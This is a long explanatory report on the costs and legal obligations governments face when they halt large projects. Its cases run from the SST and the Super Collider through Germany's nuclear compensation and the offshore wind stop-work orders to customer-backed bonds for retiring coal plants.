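President Kennedy committed the government to the SST in June 1963, soon after Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. He told Congress that the project might have to stop if its technical problems proved too hard, if it could not make money, or if the public would not tolerate its sonic booms. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, concludes that all three were true by 1969.

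Boeing's design had grown to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and a heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the program, exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, even though the booms were weaker than those Boeing's aircraft would make. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavorable and one recommended ending the program, but he continued it.

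The House approved the next year's money for the SST by only 176–172, and in December 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 against it. The two houses could not agree, so they funded the program temporarily until March 30, 1971, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Both houses voted against the SST that March. The House reversed its vote in May, but the Senate voted 58–37 against reviving the program, Reuters reported in *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), published in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

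*The Supersonic Transport* attributes the final votes on the SST mainly to money, although noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere had made the aircraft a national issue. The federal budget was tight, and expert witnesses had described the aircraft as premature and barely economic. Fifteen prominent economists who agreed on little else, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against it.

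### A collider without foreign money

The Super Collider would have collided protons at nearly the speed of light in a 54-mile underground ring. The Department of Energy told Congress in 1989 that it would cost $5.9 billion and raised the estimate to $8.2 billion in 1991. By October 1993, unofficial estimates ran from $11 billion to $13 billion. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) shows that the department could have given Congress a realistic figure much earlier, because its own independent estimators had put the cost at $11.8 billion in 1990. The official estimate left out about $1.2 billion of known costs, including $500 million for the detectors to record the collisions. The project's managers said Congress had raised the cost by spreading the funding over more years, but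 the Inspector General attributed only $2 billion of the increase to that.

The department had also counted on other countries to pay part of the cost. *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that against a goal of $1.7 billion, the project had received or been pledged about $15 million, all of it in labor and materials from India, Russia and China. The department hoped Japan would give the most, but Japan wanted to see firm support in Congress first, and many members were waiting for foreign money.

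The House voted 280–150 in June 1993 to stop the collider. The Senate voted 57–42 in September to keep it, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*. The House then voted 282–143 to insist on stopping it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993), and the Senate's negotiators gave way two days later.

Hardly anyone in these debates criticized the physics. "It is good science," said Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, but "it simply is not affordable science." The federal deficit was about $300 billion, and many new members had promised to cut spending. The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) reports that 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the collider. It also describes officials struggling to explain why they lacked an accounting system that could track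 the spending accurately.

### Termination for convenience

Most large US government contracts contain a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end the work whenever it chooses, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government then pays for the work already done, normally with a reasonable profit, and covers the cost of closing down. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work.

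Suppose a company agrees to build equipment for the government for $10 million and expects to spend $8 million. The government stops the work halfway, when the company has spent $4 million. The company can collect that $4 million, about $1 million of profit on the finished half, and the expenses of closing down the work. A private customer who broke the same contract would normally owe the other $1 million of profit too.

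The government can pay much less if the contractor is at fault. The Defense Department terminated the Navy's A-12 aircraft contract for default because the contractors could not finish the aircraft on schedule, and the contractors wanted this changed to a termination for convenience. GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* explains that the change would substantially increase the government's liability, making it responsible for most of the contractors' costs.

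The SST's contracts were more generous to the companies than the usual clause. Boeing and General Electric, the engine builder, had agreed to pay part of the development costs, but the government had to refund their share if it terminated for convenience. It also had to terminate if it failed to provide enough money on time. The companies could therefore lose their money if the aircraft did not sell, but not if Congress stopped paying for it.

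The FAA had been setting money aside for this refund, which would have reached $54.2 million by mid-1968. In 1967 the House Appropriations Committee told it to spend the reserve on the aircraft instead, reasoning that termination was unlikely and that the government would have to pay its debts anyway. GAO ruled this legal. Spending the reserve made the program look cheaper that year and left a later Congress to find the money for the refund.

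In May 1971, immediately after refusing to revive the SST, the Senate voted 92–3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it. The Press's *S.S.T. Move* (1971) reports that the Senate approved $155.8 million and the House cut this to $97.3 million. According to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 144*, the House voted 307–99 in July to accept a Senate amendment on the termination money, so the final amount was probably closer to the Senate's.

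Closing the Super Collider took longer because the work involved 1,278 subcontracts. By February 1994 the Energy Department had ended all but two. It let those two continue because they were cheaper to finish than to end, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). The larger one needed another $544,000 of work, while ending it would have cost about $632,000.

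Officials first guessed that closing the whole project could cost $1.1 billion, including a settlement with Texas. By March 1994 they had a firmer estimate of $568 million without Texas:

| Closing cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ending subcontracts | $173 million |
| Severance for employees | $78 million |
| Restoring the site | $25 million |
| Administration, security, disposal and other costs | $292 million |
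| Total | $568 million |

Congress had given the department $640 million for the shutdown, and another $95 million was left over from the previous year. The department still asked for $180 million more, which its officials described to GAO as a "placeholder". In its *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request*, the department expected the money it already had to be enough, even after settling with Texas. If it spent the full $735 million, the collider cost federal taxpayers about $2.3 billion, with nearly a third going to the shutdown.

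The lead contractor, Universities Research Association, bore little financial risk. Its contract made the government responsible even for willful misconduct by the association's staff, unless those at fault were its most senior officials. The Inspector General criticized this arrangement, but the department replied that the clauses had caused no significant problems.

### Losses outside the contracts

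Contractors could recover their costs, but their employees had no similar claim to their jobs. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, attributes 7,500 layoffs to the end of the SST. Boeing was already shrinking, and the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* traces much of that contraction to a slump in airliner orders. The number of production workers in the US aerospace industry fell from nearly 800,000 to just over 400,000. The SST layoffs equaled about 2 percent of that decline, so keeping the program would have done little to prevent it.

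Airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft and put money into the program. The Senate decided to include them in the termination payments, so taxpayers also covered the airlines' loss, even though the airlines had taken a commercial risk on an aircraft that did not yet exist.

The Super Collider's employees did better than Boeing's. The Energy Department offered 60 days' pay, $15,000 and a period of continued health and life insurance to 2,595 people, at an average cost of about $30,000 each. It first limited the offer to employees of the laboratory and its main on-site contractors, then extended it to those at three companies' magnet factories, but not to employees of the other subcontractors.

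For physicists, the larger loss was years of specialized training and planning. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had warned of this during the June debate, arguing that Congress owed young scientists a decision it would "stick with" (American Institute of Physics, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993). Some of the collider's physicists later joined experiments in Europe, while others left physics for finance or computing.

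Texas had the largest financial claim. It had borrowed $500 million for the collider, half through bonds backed by the state's full credit and half through lease revenue bonds. Unlike the WPPSS bonds, the lease revenue bonds did not depend on income from the project. American Banker's *Texas commission to price $250 million of lease bonds for Super Collider* explains that the state would make the payments from its general budget and that investors had no claim on the collider itself. Some analysts thought the arrangement gave both governments a reason to keep funding the project. When Congress withdrew anyway, Texas kept paying. Its deputy treasurer said a default "would be foolish" because it would endanger the state's credit rating, according to American Banker's *Texas says collider bondholders will be paid*.

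Texas asked the federal government for $539 million. American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider* describes a settlement that looks better than full repayment:

| What Texas received | Stated value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $145 million |
| Land, buildings and equipment | $510 million |
| Grant for a cancer-treatment center using part of the collider | $65 million |
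| Total | $720 million |

Texas could use only the $145 million to repay its debt, and that covered 27 percent of the claim. The property was probably worth far less than $510 million to anyone else. GAO's *Procedures Followed in Awarding Grants to Study Uses of Collider's Assets* (1994) gives the book value of the collider's assets as about $518 million, which suggests that the settlement based the property's value on its original cost. Texas had originally provided some of the land.

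The site, near Waxahachie, had about 15 miles of tunnels and access shafts. The original construction contractor planned to refill the tunnel, but consultants advised that letting it flood would be better and cheaper. That helped cut the estimate for restoring the site from $110 million to $25 million. A state panel considered about 60 ideas for reusing the project's assets. One of its favorites, a superconductor research center, would have cost $20 million to $40 million a year to run, and the Energy Department did not plan to ask Congress for the money. Investors later planned a data center there, but the plan failed, and in 2012 the chemical company Magnablend bought the main buildings.

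### Why past spending saved neither project

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993. In April 1992, GAO had predicted in its testimony *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* that Congress would become more likely to continue the project as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help.

One reason is that the cost of finishing the collider rose even as the country spent money on it. In January 1991 the department said the collider would cost $8.2 billion in total. By October 1993 the country had spent $2 billion, and finishing would cost at least $9 billion more. GAO had testified that June that more than 80 percent of the project remained to be done, including some of its riskiest parts.

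This does not explain the cancellation of the SST, which was much further along. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for the aircraft, estimated that the program needed another $300 million beyond the roughly $1 billion already committed. But that money would have paid for prototypes, and Nixon had promised not to start production until he was satisfied about the aircraft's environmental effects. The government would have recovered its investment only after Boeing sold 300 aircraft, more than twice as many as airlines had ordered.

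Stopping also looked more expensive than continuing in the short run. In May 1971 the Senate removed $85.3 million in development money, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, and then approved closing payments of nearly twice that. But the $85.3 million would not have finished the project, and the government would still have owed contractors the refund if Congress stopped later. In 2008 GAO reached a similar view of defense programs in a report whose title, listed in LegiStorm's *Contract termination*, calls termination costs "generally not a compelling reason" to continue.

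A better explanation may be that few people stood to lose money they had already spent. LILCO's shareholders and V.C. Summer's owners fought over billions of dollars that they might never recover, but Boeing and General Electric could recover their costs, and Texas's bondholders expected payment whatever happened. Texas itself was the main exception, but it was only one state. Most of the other defenders wanted future work, and there were too few of them. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of SST subcontracts by state, the economist George Eads produced another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. In 1993, when Congress kept funding the space station, a spokesman for the Super Collider said the collider was large enough to attract attention but did not support enough jobs across the country to save it.

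Annual funding helped opponents too. They could lose one year and try again the next, while supporters had to win every time.

### Did foreign rivals make stopping harder?

Competition from Concorde was a strong reason to start the SST, because Kennedy and his advisers feared losing a major export industry. It was a weak reason to continue the program. By 1969, one of Nixon's review panels had concluded that the foreign threat "was not materializing", because Concorde would be noisy and expensive to run. Nixon still justified the program by the need to lead the world in air transport. Eads reminded Congress that it had heard a similar plea after the Second World War, when Britain financed the Comet, an early jet airliner. The Comet was expensive to operate, and several broke up in flight.

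The panel was right about Concorde. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that Britain and France built 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union built 17 Tu-144s, all with heavy subsidies. Air France and British Airways each took seven production Concordes at far below list price. The United States contributed to this result by banning supersonic commercial flights over land in 1972, but the ban would have hurt an American SST as well. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Boeing later worked on another supersonic airliner but gave up because it was unclear whether it could sell one.

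The Super Collider's rival was a machine planned by CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Brown told the House that the United States had to build the Super Collider to keep its lead in high-energy physics. His argument failed, though it was largely correct. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and built it in an existing tunnel. The machine was designed for about a third of the Super Collider's collision energy, but in 2012 CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades.

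European competition had also made the Super Collider harder to finance. The head of Britain's science funding council said that if Britain had the $15 million the Americans expected from it, it would spend the money on the European machine. Losing the race to CERN hurt the United States less than losing an export industry would have, because CERN published its results and American physicists worked on its experiments.

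## When must a government compensate the owners of a project it halts?

Many projects that governments halt, unlike the SST and the Super Collider, have private owners, and the government often owes them nothing. To get compensation, an owner generally needs a claim under a constitution, a contract or a treaty.

In the United States, the Constitution bans the government from taking property without compensation, and utilities invoked this ban over their cancelled reactors. If the government has not seized anything, the owner has to show that the halt was severe or unfair enough to amount to a taking.

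An owner with a government contract or lease can sue for breach if the government breaks an important promise. Some contracts let the government stop the work and specify what it then owes, as the SST contracts did. But a permit is usually not a contract, so many projects have official approval without a government promise that the owner can enforce.

Foreign owners may also be able to claim damages from the government through investor-state arbitration, in which a tribunal decides claims brought under a treaty. The treaty must cover the investment and the date of the halt. The owners must show that the government broke the treaty, for example by expropriating the investment without compensation or treating them unfairly.

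All three kinds of claim usually lead to compensation, often years later. An owner who wants to keep building has to ask a court to overturn the halt.

### Why safety rules usually survive US takings law

The Supreme Court set out the main test in 1978, after New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a 50-story office building above it. Courts consider how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. A physical seizure counts heavily against the government, while a rule that spreads burdens across many owners is easier to defend. These factors have no fixed weights, and *Penn Cent. Transp. Co. v. New York City* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978) describes the test as essentially an ad hoc inquiry into the facts of each case.

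New York won *Penn Central* 6–3, largely because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the terminal. The Court also measured the loss against the whole property. By that measure, a company that loses a $200 million expansion of a site worth $1 billion in total has lost 20 percent of its property rather than 100 percent. Karst writes in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* that the case illustrates how hard it is to convince the Court that a regulation is a taking.

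Under the test, a general safety rule usually does not require compensation. It applies to everyone in the same position, the government acquires nothing, and companies in a hazardous industry have reason to expect stricter rules. Even a very large loss may not entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in a residential district without compensation, although one owner said his land would fall in value from $800,000 to $60,000. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for more urgent uses.

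Landowners have a better chance of compensation if a rule leaves their land with no economic use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that the government must normally pay then, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. But it added that owners of movable commercial property should know that new rules might make that property worthless. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a temporary, 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain value when the moratorium ended.

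### What Germany paid for closing its reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a court can require payment for some losses from a halt and not for others. In 2002 the German parliament decided to end nuclear power but set no final date. It gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, which owners could transfer to newer plants. In December 2010 a new government increased the allowances by an average of 12 years' production per plant. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, parliament cancelled the increase and, for the first time, fixed a closing date for every reactor, with the last to close by the end of 2022.

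The utilities argued that this was expropriation. Clean Energy Wire cites a German newspaper's estimate that their claims came to about €19 billion. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the expropriation argument because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the property. It upheld most of the law, but it also held that a restriction short of expropriation can be unconstitutional if it puts an unreasonable burden on the owner and offers nothing in return. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) divides the losses as follows:

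| Loss | Did the state have to make up for it? | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances from 2002 that two companies could not use before the closing dates | Yes | Parliament had granted them to make up for the original phase-out, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Spending on plants between December 8, 2010 and March 16, 2011 that the reversal made worthless | Yes | Parliament had itself encouraged the spending |
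| The extra 12 years of production | No | It was a recent political decision, and the companies had done nothing to earn it |

The extra 12 years were by far the largest item. The Court accepted that parliament could cancel them even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German plants. It reasoned that a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance, so lawmakers may respond to an event that changes only how people see the risk.

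Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had given parliament until June 2018 to correct the law, and parliament passed an amendment that never took effect. In 2020 the Court ruled that lawmakers still had not done what it required, according to the Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). The environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, was therefore wrong when she said after the earlier ruling that the companies' "demands for billions are now off the table", as Seed Daily reported.

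Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also begun an arbitration against Germany in 2012. It sought about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. The German utilities could not make the same claim against their own government. The Constitutional Court also made an exception to let Vattenfall bring a complaint despite its state ownership, so the company had two ways to seek payment.

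In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, and the companies agreed to drop all their cases. Vattenfall was to receive €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. According to Greentech Media, the payments to Vattenfall and RWE were mainly for electricity they could no longer generate, while those to EnBW and E.ON were for wasted investment. E.ON also gained the right to use its share of the allowances from two plants it owned jointly with Vattenfall.

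The total was about 13 percent of the €19 billion estimate. Vattenfall received about 30 percent of what it had sought in arbitration. Its chief executive called the deal a "conservative implementation" of the court rulings that was "in the end" acceptable, according to S&P Global. The government paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of lost production. At that price, Vattenfall's payment would cover about 43 million megawatt-hours, or roughly four years' output from one large reactor.

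Germany could have avoided paying most of this compensation. The Court pointed out that a different order of closing dates would have let the companies use their 2002 allowances without delaying the end of nuclear power.

### Leases, pipelines and coal plants

In the United States, owners have had more success suing over a broken lease than bringing a takings claim. In 1981 Mobil and Marathon paid the federal government $156 million for leases to explore for oil off North Carolina. In 1990 Congress passed a law that delayed approval of their plans for longer than the leases allowed. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government had broken the leases and must return the full amount. The companies did not have to prove that they would have found oil or made a profit.

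TC Energy, the Canadian company behind the Keystone XL oil pipeline, had no such contract. After President Biden revoked the pipeline's permit in January 2021, the company sought $15 billion and called the revocation unfair and politically driven, according to its *Media statement* (2024). The tribunal never decided whether the revocation was unfair or politically driven. TC Energy's claim relied on the North American Free Trade Agreement, which had ended less than seven months before the revocation. The successor agreement let investors bring claims over older investments for another three years, but two of the three arbitrators held that this did not cover government actions taken after the old treaty ended, the C.D. Howe Institute (2024) explains. Public Citizen notes that the new agreement abolished investor-state arbitration between the United States and Canada except for those older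 investments. Alberta's taxpayers were also exposed, because the province had agreed in 2020 to invest about $1.5 billion in the pipeline.

Italy banned new oil and gas projects near its coast and refused the British company Rockhopper permission to develop a field in the Adriatic. Rockhopper reportedly sought about $275 million. In 2022 a tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment and awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The annulment left open whether Italy owed compensation, and the rules allow a new tribunal to hear the dispute.

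In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law banning the burning of coal for electricity, which gave the newest plants until 2030. RWE sought €1.4 billion in arbitration and Uniper about €1 billion. Uniper withdrew its claim as a condition of its rescue by the German government, and RWE withdrew after Germany's highest civil court ruled against such arbitration between EU investors and EU countries. A Dutch court had already rejected their claims in 2022, finding that the companies could have foreseen restrictions on coal when they built the plants and that the law gave them reasonable time to adapt. Vattenfall had to close its older Hemweg plant within weeks of the law's passage, and the Dutch government paid it €52.5 million.

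| Case | Amount sought | Result | Deciding ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobil Oil v. United States* | $156 million | Full refund | The government broke the leases |
| Keystone XL | $15 billion | Nothing | The treaty had ended before the revocation |
| Rockhopper v. Italy | about $275 million | €190 million awarded, then annulled | An arbitrator's failure to disclose |
| RWE and Uniper v. Netherlands | about €2.4 billion together | Nothing | Long notice and foreseeable rules in the Dutch court; the companies withdrew their arbitrations |

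The three arbitration disputes ended for reasons unrelated to whether the halt was fair, so they are weak evidence about what a government would owe for a similar halt. The German and Dutch court rulings are more informative. Both courts were more sympathetic to owners whom the government had encouraged to invest, and less so to those who had plenty of warning.

### The stop-work orders against offshore wind

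Developers of American wind farms tried to get halted projects restarted instead of waiting to sue for damages. In April 2025 the Trump administration ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, off New York. Equinor was spending up to $50 million a week, with 11 vessels on standby, and said in May that it would have to abandon the project within days, according to Fortune (2025). Abandoning it would have cost up to $2.7 billion, the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration allows New York offshore wind project to restart construction* reports. The administration lifted the order that month after talks with New York's governor, without a court case. The interior secretary welcomed her willingness to move forward on natural gas pipelines, according to Utility Dive. At $50 million a week, the delay would have cost Equinor about $235 million.

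In August the administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, when the project was 80 percent complete and the developers had invested $5 billion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, the project company sued to have the order set aside but did not ask for damages. The company argued that the order was arbitrary, that the government had given it no hearing, and that the agency lacked the authority to stop an approved project without adequate reasons. Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume in September.

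On December 22, 2025, the administration stopped all five wind farms then under construction in federal waters. It cited classified concerns about radar interference. Courts let each of them resume within six weeks:

| Project | Share complete | Reported cost of the halt | Date of court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 87% | over $1.4 million a day | January 12 |
| Empire Wind | 60% | up to $50 million a week in the 2025 halt | January 15 |
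| Coastal Virginia | over 70% | $5 million a day for vessels alone | January 16 |
| Vineyard Wind | nearly complete | — | January 27 |
| Sunrise Wind | 45% | $1.25–2.5 million a day | February 2 |

National Law Review's *Court Lifts Stop-Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) describes the first three rulings. Lamberth said the agency had waited a month to act on the classified report and had not explained how stopping construction would reduce the risk. Another judge found no evidence of an imminent threat that required a halt. These rulings were preliminary, but Bittle's *The US offshore wind industry finally gets a break* reports that the government let the deadline for appealing them pass. A former Interior Department lawyer told Bittle he would have been very surprised by that if the security concerns had been genuine.

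A short halt can do lasting damage because construction vessels have other bookings. Revolution Wind had its installation vessels only until February, according to The Maritime Executive. Sunrise Wind's developer had spent $7 billion and warned that the project might be canceled if the stoppage lasted beyond the first week of February, according to CT Mirror.

The court orders let the developers resume work but did not repay them for the delay. Coastal Virginia's owner, the utility Dominion, put its loss at $228 million, or about $9 million a day between the halt and the ruling. Dominion normally charges the project's costs to its customers. But WMRA's *Pause on Virginia offshore wind farm cost Dominion more than $200M* (2026) explains that a settlement with the state regulator bars it from charging them for costs above $11.3 billion. The February 2026 estimate of the project's cost was $11.5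 billion, so Dominion would have to pay about $200 million itself.

### Buying back the wind leases

After failing to stop the five wind farms, the administration began paying companies to give up leases where they had not started building. By September 2026 it had agreed to pay nearly $4 billion for about a dozen leases, according to Gallucci in *Trump's $4B in offshore wind buyouts spur legal blowback from states*. The first deal refunded the French company TotalEnergies the $795 million it had paid for a lease off New York and New Jersey and the $133 million it had paid for one off North Carolina. TotalEnergies promised to invest the larger refund in fossil fuel projects. RWE is to receive $1.22 billion for three leases.

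The money comes from the Judgment Fund, which Congress set up to pay court judgments and settle lawsuits against the government. Eight states are suing to overturn two of the deals. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office argues that the law allows the government to cancel an offshore lease only after a hearing and a finding that continuing it would probably cause serious harm. It also says there was no imminent lawsuit to settle. An administration spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the Justice Department had reviewed and approved the settlements.

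*Mobil Oil* gives the companies a plausible argument for a refund. If the government intended to block every project, it may have made the leases useless and so owed the companies their money back. The Santa Barbara Independent reports that the settlement with one California developer, Golden State Wind, cited classified military concerns that would have stopped its project. But the companies had not proved a breach, and a leaseholder that changes its mind usually gets nothing. Shell, for example, lost $2.1 billion when it gave up oil leases near Alaska in 2022, according to Gallucci.

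The refunds may also exceed what the government's opposition cost the companies. Inflation, higher interest rates and supply problems had made offshore wind much less attractive since some of the leases were sold in 2022. James Sallee, a business professor quoted by Gallucci, compared the refund policy to spending billions "to shoot a corpse". A company that gets back its full purchase price also avoids the losses caused by those market changes.

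### Do damages claims deter governments?

Environmental groups have long argued that the threat of arbitration discourages governments from halting polluting projects. Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada said such lawsuits had been "giving governments cold feet", according to The Canadian Press' *TC Energy's US$15B Keystone XL claim thrown out by trade tribunal* (2024). Some evidence supports this. In 2009 Vattenfall sought €1.4 billion from Germany over Hamburg's limits on a coal plant's use of river water. The parties settled, and Hamburg loosened the limits. In 2013 New Zealand said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges against Australia before requiring plain packaging for cigarettes.

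However, Germany kept to its nuclear phase-out through ten years of litigation, and the government said the 2021 settlement had "no consequences" for the phase-out. The Netherlands defended its coal law against claims of about €2.4 billion. The Trump administration stopped five wind farms on which developers had spent many billions of dollars, and showed little sign that it feared having to compensate them.

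These examples probably understate the deterrent effect, because a government that decides against a halt for fear of damages may never say so. The effect should also be greater for small countries. Germany paid €2.4 billion, less than 0.1 percent of its annual output, a decade after the decision and under a different governing coalition. A poor country facing a claim of the same size might not be able to take the risk.

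The threat of damages probably affects how a rich country halts a project more than whether it does. Lawmakers can reduce what they owe by giving long notice, treating competitors alike and keeping earlier promises about how long a plant may run. The Trump administration's main obstacle was that courts overturned its orders within weeks. It then used compensation to stop projects that it might not have been able to stop by order.

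## How do customer-backed bonds pay for closing coal plants early?

A utility that stands to lose its investment in a coal plant has good reason to fight early closure, as the owners of the Dutch plants did. The unrecovered investment can be large even at old plants, because utilities keep adding equipment to them. Several American states have dealt with this through ratepayer-backed securitization, in which the utility refinances the unrecovered amount with low-interest bonds and its customers repay the bonds through a charge they cannot avoid.

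### How the bonds work

First, a state law turns the right to collect a future charge from customers into property that a utility can sell. Michigan passed such a law, Act 142, in 2000, and New Mexico's is called the Energy Transition Act. The state usually also pledges not to weaken the charge before the bonds are repaid. The bonds for WPPSS plants 4 and 5 failed because no statute authorized the local utilities' promise to pay. With customer-backed bonds, the legislature authorizes the charge before anyone lends.

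The utility then applies to its commission for a financing order, which sets the amount it may refinance. Once final, the order is irrevocable. Ordinary rate decisions are much less secure. After SCE&G abandoned V.C. Summer, for example, South Carolina's legislature temporarily cut the utility's rates.

The order creates a separate charge on customers' bills. North Carolina's version of the law, *GS 62-172*, makes the charge "nonbypassable" and applies it to every retail customer. Customers who switch to another electricity supplier generally still owe such a charge as long as they use the local wires.

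The commission periodically adjusts the charge, in what is called a true-up, so that it raises enough to pay bondholders. In a true-up for some older coal bonds, the Michigan Public Service Commission (2024) calculated that nearly $35 million was due in the next period, including about $30 million of principal, $4.2 million of interest and some fees. Suppose a utility's bonds require $40 million a year and its customers are expected to use 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so the charge is 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If customers use 10 percent less than expected, the charge raises $4 million too little. The commission then raises the charge to about 0.24 cents the next year to make up the shortfall and allow for the lower sales.

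The utility sets up a special-purpose company to issue the bonds. This company exists only to own the right to the charge and borrow against it. An *Amended Report and Order* from Missouri's regulator on one such plan describes the assets as legally isolated inside the company. If the utility goes bankrupt, its creditors should therefore have no claim on the charge.

The special-purpose company sells the bonds and pays the proceeds to the utility, which uses the cash to repay its lenders and shareholders. The old plant leaves the rate base, so the utility stops earning a return on it. The Michigan Public Service Commission describes the process as replacing relatively expensive debt and equity with cheaper debt.

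### What customers save and shareholders give up

Suppose a utility closes a coal plant with $500 million still to recover from customers. Without bonds, customers would pay a 9 percent return on that balance, including the income tax on the utility's profit. The bonds would pay 5 percent interest. Over 20 years of equal annual payments, customers would pay $54.8 million a year without bonds and $40.1 million with them, a saving of $14.7 million a year, or 27 percent. The cost of issuing the bonds would reduce the saving slightly.

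Suppose the utility had raised half the $500 million from lenders at 5 percent and half from shareholders, who earn 9.75 percent after the utility pays a 25 percent income tax. In the first year, customers would have paid $45 million in financing costs, made up of $12.5 million of interest, $24.4 million of profit and $8.1 million of tax. The bonds replace this with $25 million of interest, which saves customers $20 million. Shareholders give up the profit, and the government collects less corporate tax.

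But shareholders also get their $250 million back at once. If they can earn 9.75 percent elsewhere at similar risk, they lose nothing. Many utilities would put the money into new plants, on which the commission lets them earn a full return.

The bonds look less generous to customers when compared with the other ways in which commissions have treated closed or cancelled plants:

| Treatment of the $500 million | What customers pay | Total paid | Value to investors at 9 percent |
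|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | $54.8 million a year for 20 years | $1,095 million | $500 million |
| Bonds | $40.1 million a year for 20 years | $802 million | $500 million |
| Ten-year compromise, no return | $50 million a year for 10 years | $500 million | $321 million |
| Strict used-and-useful rule | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

### Two deals and a dispute

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, agreed in 2019 to retire two coal units at its Karn plant by 2023. *Securitization cases*, by the consumer advocacy group CUB of Michigan, reports that the company asked to raise $702.8 million through bonds. In December 2020 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved up to $688.3 million, made up of $677.7 million for the units' unrecovered book value and $10.6 million for other costs, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Michigan PSC approves low-interest securitization bonds for Consumers Energy*.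 The company arranged the sale of $646 million of bonds in December 2023, after the units had closed (Consumers Energy, 2023).

The company got different terms for its larger Campbell coal plant. Its parent, CMS Energy (2026), reports that the commission agreed to let it recover Campbell's remaining book value without bonds and earn 9.0 percent on shareholders' money. The company is usually allowed 9.9 percent, according to Utility Dive. In the $500 million example, cutting the rate by 0.9 percentage points would save customers about $3 million in the first year, whereas bonds would cut the return they pay by $20 million.

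In New Mexico, customers, regulators and the utility fought over who would keep the savings. In April 2020, the state's commission authorized Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM) to issue up to $360.1 million of bonds for its share of the San Juan coal plant. The plant closed in September 2022, but PNM planned to delay selling the bonds until its next rate case, more than a year later. Until then, customers would keep paying the old rates, which included a return on the plant. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *PRC Approves Settlement Requiring PNM To Provide $115 Million In Credits* reports that the commission had approved the closure on the understanding that PNM would issue the bonds when San Juan shut.

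The commission had ordered PNM in June 2022 to credit customers for the savings. PNM appealed, and the state's supreme court let it withhold the credits during the appeal. The Journal (2022) warned that customers might keep paying for the closed plant for years. PNM settled in 2023 and, according to the New Mexico Attorney General, agreed to give customers $115 million in credits over one year, plus a further credit if the bonds' interest rate exceeded 5.5 percent.

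The $115 million was nearly a third of what the commission had authorized PNM to borrow, so the timing of a bond sale can matter as much to customers as its interest rate. Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group that had opposed the delay, still supports using bonds to finance the closure in its statement *PNM drops state Supreme Court appeal*.

### Should shareholders get all their money back?

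Critics object that customers are paying for a plant that no longer serves them. *Securitization in Action*, from RMI, a research group that promotes clean energy, responds that regulators already make customers pay for coal plants that retire early, and that bonds reduce what they pay. This argument is convincing if the state would otherwise have allowed the utility a full return, but much less so if it would have applied the used-and-useful rule.

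The bonds also protect shareholders from a disallowance. Under the ten-year compromise, investors would lose $179 million of the $500 million in the example. Customers' payments under that compromise would be worth $386 million on the day of closure at 5 percent interest, so the bonds cost customers $114 million more.

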